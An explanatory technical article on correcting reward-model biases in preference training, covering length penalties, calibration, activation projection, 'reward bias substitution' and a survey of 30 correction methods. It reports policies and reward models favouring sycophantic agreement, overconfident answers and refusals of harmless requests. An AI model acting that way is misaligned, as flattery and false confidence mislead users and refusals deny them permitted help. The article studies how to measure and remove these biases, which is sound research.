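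Training on altered pairs can also overcorrect. The rewriting adds the feature only to rejected responses, so the reward model can reduce its loss by penalising the feature everywhere. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment with bold text, a few hundred one-sided pairs were enough to create a strong preference, and a similar number might create a strong aversion.

Changing the weight of existing pairs carries a similar risk. Lamparth and colleagues describe a case from *Patterning in Practice* (2026) in which reweighting the dataset lowered a reward model's score on one set of easy safety comparisons by 44 points. The method gave less weight to pairs in which a long, helpful answer beat a short refusal, so the new reward model tended to favour refusals of harmless requests.

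### Separating length from quality during training

Another approach lets the reward model learn the length bias, but in a part that the developer can throw away. ODIN (2024) gives the reward model two scoring layers:

r(x, y) = r_quality(x, y) + r_length(x, y)

Training fits the sum of the two scores to the preference labels. It also pushes the second score to track length and the first, r_quality, to be unrelated to length. The policy then trains on r_quality alone.

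DPO has no separate score to discard, so R-DPO (2024) puts a length penalty into the loss. It assumes that the policy should maximise r(x, y) − α · |y|, where |y| is the length of the response. Solving for the reward, as in ordinary DPO, adds one term:

L = −log σ( β · log[ π(y_c|x) / π_ref(y_c|x) ] − β · log[ π(y_r|x) / π_ref(y_r|x) ] + α · ( |y_c| − |y_r| ) )

When the chosen response is longer, the last term accounts for part of the judge's choice, so training pushes the policy less strongly to raise that response's probability.

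R-DPO shortens responses but does not remove the length bias. Lamparth and colleagues report that length still explained 19% to 37% of the variance in the implicit reward in 11 of 12 settings, measured on the trained policies' own responses.

Separation can also remove too much, because length is sometimes useful. In a 2025 study by Bu and colleagues, both two-layer separation and balancing the lengths in the training data weakened the link between reward and length. But they also lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators preferred the longer response.

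### Calibrating scores and subtracting penalties

A developer who can't retrain the reward model can correct its scores afterwards. Huang and colleagues' calibration method (2025) plots scores against length for a large set of responses, fits a smooth curve f, and subtracts it:

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) − f(|y|)

Lamparth and colleagues tested this on the five reward models from the earlier study of length and hedging. They used each model to pick the best of 64 responses per prompt. On AlpacaEval, a set of everyday requests, the average size of the correlation between score and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037 across the pooled responses to all prompts, but rose from 0.103 to 0.116 among responses to the same prompt. For the Skywork model based on Qwen 8B, a slight preference for longer responses (0.065) became a stronger preference for shorter ones (−0.138).

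Suppose, for example, that one prompt has responses of 50 and 70 words, which both score 1, and a harder prompt has responses of 250 and 270 words, which both score 3. Length doesn't affect the score within either prompt, but across all four responses the score rises by about 0.01 per word. Subtracting that trend leaves the shorter response to each prompt 0.2 points ahead. Best-of-N and GRPO compare responses to the same prompt, so the calibration has biased those comparisons against length.

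Selecting responses by calibrated scores instead of the original scores lowered the win rate on AlpacaEval for two reward models, raised it for two and left it about the same for one. With the Ai2 reward model, accuracy on maths problems fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

The simplest correction subtracts a multiple of the unwanted feature:

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) − λ · φ(x, y)

Here φ might be the number of tokens or a detector's estimate of sycophancy. The penalty for agreeing with false beliefs has this form. A developer can set λ by hand or estimate it by regressing the scores on several features at once. In Papadatos and Freedman's sycophancy penalty, λ makes the penalty vary 0.75 times as much as the reward. According to Lamparth and colleagues, Papadatos and Freedman did not report whether the less sycophantic responses remained as good in other ways.

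### Removing a bias direction

Fein and colleagues edit the reward model's internal activity instead of its score. Just before the scoring layer, the network represents the prompt and response as a list of numbers, h. They look for a direction in the space of possible h values that corresponds to the bias, and remove that direction from h.

To find the direction for length, they run the reward model on long and short versions of the same correct answers. They average h over each group, subtract one average from the other, and scale the result to length 1:

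p = ( mean of h⁺ − mean of h⁻ ) / ‖ mean of h⁺ − mean of h⁻ ‖

This is a difference-of-means probe. For any new response, the method measures how far h extends along p and subtracts that part:

h_new = h − α · (p · h) · p

With α = 1, nothing along p remains. To remove several biases at once, the researchers first make the directions perpendicular to each other.

Suppose h has only two numbers, and the scoring layer computes 2h₁ − 2h₂. The average h is (5, 6) for long correct answers and (2, 2) for short ones. The difference is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives p = (0.6, 0.8). The table shows the projection applied to three responses.

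| Response | h | Score before | p · h | h after | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, correct | (2, 2) | 0 | 2.8 | (0.32, −0.24) | 1.12 |
| Long, correct | (5, 6) | −2 | 7.8 | (0.32, −0.24) | 1.12 |
| Short, wrong | (1.5, 2) | −1 | 2.5 | (0, 0) | 0 |

Before the projection, the wrong answer scores higher than the long correct one. Afterwards, the two correct answers score the same, and both score higher than the wrong one. The projection can be applied without knowing whether the reward model favoured or penalised length.

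The same method reduced the length bias in all five real reward models, including the older OpenAssistant model, which favoured long answers. For hedging, the researchers built the probe from answers with and without "I'm not entirely sure". The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when the correct answer is long or hedged.

| Reward model | Long answer: before → after | Hedged answer: before → after |
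|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant, DeBERTa | +34.2 → +0.8 | −9.4 → +3.6 |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | −11.8 → −3.0 | −30.6 → +1.5 |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | −13.9 → −3.1 | −23.1 → −1.8 |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | −7.5 → −5.5 | −27.1 → −0.8 |
| Ai2, Llama 8B | −25.0 → −6.4 | −22.6 → −0.5 |

Once the correction had removed the models' blanket bias against hedging, their scores for direct and hedged wording depended partly on whether they had judged the question correctly. On maths questions that they had judged correctly, the four newer models scored the direct wording of the right answer above the hedged wording in 60% to 74% of cases. On questions they had judged incorrectly, the figure was 45% to 61%. Before the correction, both figures were above 99%.

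The right correction strength varies between models. In a related test, the researchers added a label of low, medium or high confidence to answers, and measured how well the label the reward model scored highest predicted whether the model had chosen the right answer. For the Skywork model based on Qwen 8B, full removal raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39, but α = 1.5 reduced it to almost zero. For the Skywork model based on Llama 8B, full removal lowered the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13, probably because the direction also carried useful information about the model's uncertainty.

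The correction worked less consistently on position bias. In tests that moved the correct option around in multiple-choice maths questions, it reduced the standard deviation of the OpenAssistant model's accuracy from 27.7 to 4.3 points. For the Skywork model based on Llama 8B, the standard deviation stayed at about 7.6.

### Side effects of the projection

Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell by at most 0.8 points after any of these corrections. Fein and colleagues show statistically that the loss is below five points, but that margin is generous because the top five models on the leaderboard are only about five points apart.

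Accuracy also doesn't measure the size of the scores. For one Skywork model, removing the hedging direction reduced the average gap between chosen and rejected responses from 20.2 points to 5.2, while accuracy changed by only 0.1 points. Shrinking all scores by that factor is like making β almost four times as large, so a policy trained on the corrected reward could behave differently just because optimisation is weaker.

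The effect of the length probe also depended on the text. The researchers built the probe from maths answers, where the Ai2 model penalised length. On the varied prompts of RewardBench 2, the same model already tended to score longer responses higher, and removing the probe's direction raised the correlation between length and score from 0.37 to 0.44.

For the best-of-64 test on AlpacaEval, they therefore built new probes from AlpacaEval prompts. The average size of the same-prompt correlation with length fell from 0.10 to 0.04, and the selected responses improved for four of the five reward models. The correction also reduced the Ai2 model's length bias, but the responses it then selected won only 46.2% of comparisons with those chosen by the original scores.

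### Why sycophancy and model style resist

The sycophancy probe compares answers that agree with a user's suggestion to answers that don't. Removing its direction often reduced agreement with wrong suggestions, but it also reduced agreement with right ones.

On a general-knowledge test before the projection, a wrong suggestion led the Ai2 model to choose wrongly in 50.0% of the cases where it would otherwise have chosen correctly. A correct suggestion led it to choose correctly in 82.6% of the cases where it would otherwise have chosen wrongly. After the projection, these rates fell to 36.2% and 37.2%. On maths questions, the rate for wrong suggestions rose from 75.6% to 88.7%, while the rate for correct suggestions fell from 96.3% to 27.6%.

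The probe finds a direction for agreement in general, so the projection removes it whether the user is right or wrong. A better correction would act only when the user's suggestion is false, which requires the reward model to detect that it is false and use that information.

A preference for a particular model's style is harder still to isolate. Developers can isolate length by writing a long and a short version of the same answer, but a model's style includes its vocabulary, its structure and the content it includes. The reward for a style may also vary with the prompt. Fein and colleagues conclude that correcting along a single direction cannot remove this preference.

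### A length penalty that made answers less accurate

In the second paper, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues use the term "reward bias substitution" for a correction that reduces one bias but shifts the policy towards another, without improving its responses overall.

They trained Llama 3.2 3B Instruct with GRPO, using the Skywork reward model based on Llama 8B and prompts from UltraFeedback. Each run had 600 steps, groups of four responses and β = 0.02. The reward included a length penalty:

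r′(x, y) = r(x, y) − λ · (number of tokens) / 100

With λ = 8, fifty extra tokens lower the score by four points. The researchers tried three values of λ with four random seeds each. They then tested the trained policies on questions from TriviaQA, asking for an answer and a confidence level, and on the multiple-choice test MMLU.

| | Starting model | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
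| Average response length, in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |

The strong penalty shortened responses as intended and left MMLU scores unchanged, so a developer who checked only those two measures would have approved it. But TriviaQA accuracy fell by 15 points while stated confidence rose by 4, and confidence predicted less reliably which answers were right. Training without the penalty had none of these effects, so the penalty caused them.

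Lamparth and colleagues suggest that the policy saved words by dropping its hedges. Reward models tend to penalise hedging, so a direct answer would earn more reward and also avoid some of the length penalty. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test whether the reward model gave higher scores to confident answers among this policy's responses. The explanation also doesn't account for why more of the answers were wrong.

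The rise in confidence is also small next to the loss of accuracy, which accounts for 15 of the 19 points by which the gap between them grew. It is therefore debatable whether the penalty replaced one bias with another or mostly damaged the policy. The size of the damage is uncertain too, because the 95% interval for accuracy at λ = 8 runs from 29% to 52%.

There was also little length bias to correct, since training without a penalty added only 12 tokens. A penalty of λ = 4 was enough to reverse that increase, and the accompanying changes in accuracy and confidence were too small to distinguish clearly from noise. The clear harm came from a penalty that pushed responses well below their original length.

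Two other findings suggest that length penalties can affect different features. In a 2025 study by Miao and colleagues, policies trained with a similar penalty still got worse late in training, and the remaining problem was excessive refusal. The study did not compare their refusals with those of a policy trained without the penalty. Lamparth and colleagues also analysed 14,375 responses from eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the others, so a length penalty might favour them. However, sycophancy did not change significantly in the GRPO runs.

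### Why a fixed test set cannot tell these outcomes apart

Lamparth and colleagues classify a correction by its effect on the optimised policy. A success raises the true reward without changing other unwanted features. Substitution changes another unwanted feature without raising the true reward. Over-correction lowers the true reward without changing any other unwanted feature.

A fixed test set shows how the correction changes the scores of responses already collected, but not which responses a policy will move towards. That depends on which features occur together in the policy's own responses, as the covariance condition implies.

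In an example adapted from their proof, a reward model adds up scores for length, confidence and quality, but only quality matters. The correction removes the length score. It looks perfect in the test set, where the three features are unrelated. Four developers then use the corrected reward, each with a different reference model. Assume each feature follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and β = 1. Removing the length score then lowers the average of each other feature by that feature's correlation with length, or raises it if the correlation is negative.

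| In the reference model's responses, longer ones are | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| worse (correlation −0.5) | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| worse (−0.5) and less confident (−0.5) | +0.5 | +0.5 | Success with a side effect |
| slightly better (+0.1) and less confident (−0.5) | +0.5 | −0.1 | Substitution |
| better (+0.5) | 0 | −0.5 | Over-correction |

In the second and third cases, rewarding length had been holding confidence down, so removing that reward lets confidence rise. All four developers see identical results on the test set because they use the same responses and the same two reward models. Adding more features to the test set, or even the true quality of every response, would not distinguish the four cases, because the difference is in the reference models.

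A developer can separate the cases by training one policy on the original reward and another on the corrected one, then comparing the average quality, confidence and other features of their responses. This works almost by definition, since those averages define the outcomes. The developer needs to compare several features because quality alone could not distinguish the first case from the second, or harmful substitution from over-correction.

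The proof shows that a fixed test set cannot guarantee the outcome, but such a test may still be informative. Lamparth and colleagues cite a study of ten reward models in which accuracy on a standard benchmark had a rank correlation of 0.75 with results under best-of-N and 0.61 with results under PPO. They also note an exception when the test responses come from the reference model, because a developer who knows β can then weight each response by exp(r/β) to estimate what the optimal policy would do. The estimate becomes unreliable when that policy favours responses that the reference model rarely produces.

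### The survey of 30 published methods

Lamparth and colleagues then examined 30 published works on correcting biases in preference learning.

| Evidence about the optimised policy | Works |
|---|---|
| True reward fell in at least one setting | 5 |
| True reward rose, but the work did not report all the other features needed | 12 |
| No measurement of the change in true reward | 13 |

None provided enough evidence to show success by their standard, and none measured the policy's confidence, although length corrections seem likely to affect it.

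Many of the 25 methods in the last two rows may work well, but the evidence to show it is missing. A bad result in one setting is enough to put a method in the first row. Fein and colleagues' projection is there because of its result with the Ai2 model, even though it improved the other four models. The standard comes from the survey itself, and most of the methods came out before anyone had proposed it.

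### Checks for developers

Lamparth and colleagues recommend a set of checks that a developer could run before relying on a correction:

- Use the original and corrected rewards in best-of-N or a short reinforcement-learning run, starting from the same reference model.
- Compare the resulting responses for correctness, length, confidence and sycophancy, with a measure of quality that does not share the reward model's criteria.
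- Repeat the comparison with a reference model from a different family.
- Measure any remaining bias among responses to the same prompt, since pooled figures can hide it.
- Report the standard deviation of the scores before and after, to reveal any change of scale.
- If quality falls, try weaker versions of the correction. If one of them improves quality, the original was too strong. If none does, the feature probably carried useful information.

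The hardest requirement to meet is a trustworthy measure of quality. Trivia questions have known answers, but developers use reward models mainly for tasks that don't. For those tasks, another model or a human judge usually measures quality, and either will have its own biases. Someone must also decide which features are unwanted, which is difficult when features such as length and confidence are often partly relevant to quality.

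The definition of substitution is also broad, because it counts any change in another unwanted feature, including a decrease. In the original proof, the second bias decreases in the case labelled as substitution, so a developer should look at the direction of a change as well as its size. Comparing averages can also miss changes. For example, a policy that became more confident on hard questions and less confident on easy ones might show no change in average confidence.

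Even a thorough comparison covers only the features on the developer's list. Lamparth and colleagues suggest extending the list with automated searches for reward-model biases, then measuring each new candidate in the optimised policy's responses. Their own experiment would have needed a broader search than the one Wang and colleagues ran on the same Skywork reward model, because that search did not test for stated confidence.
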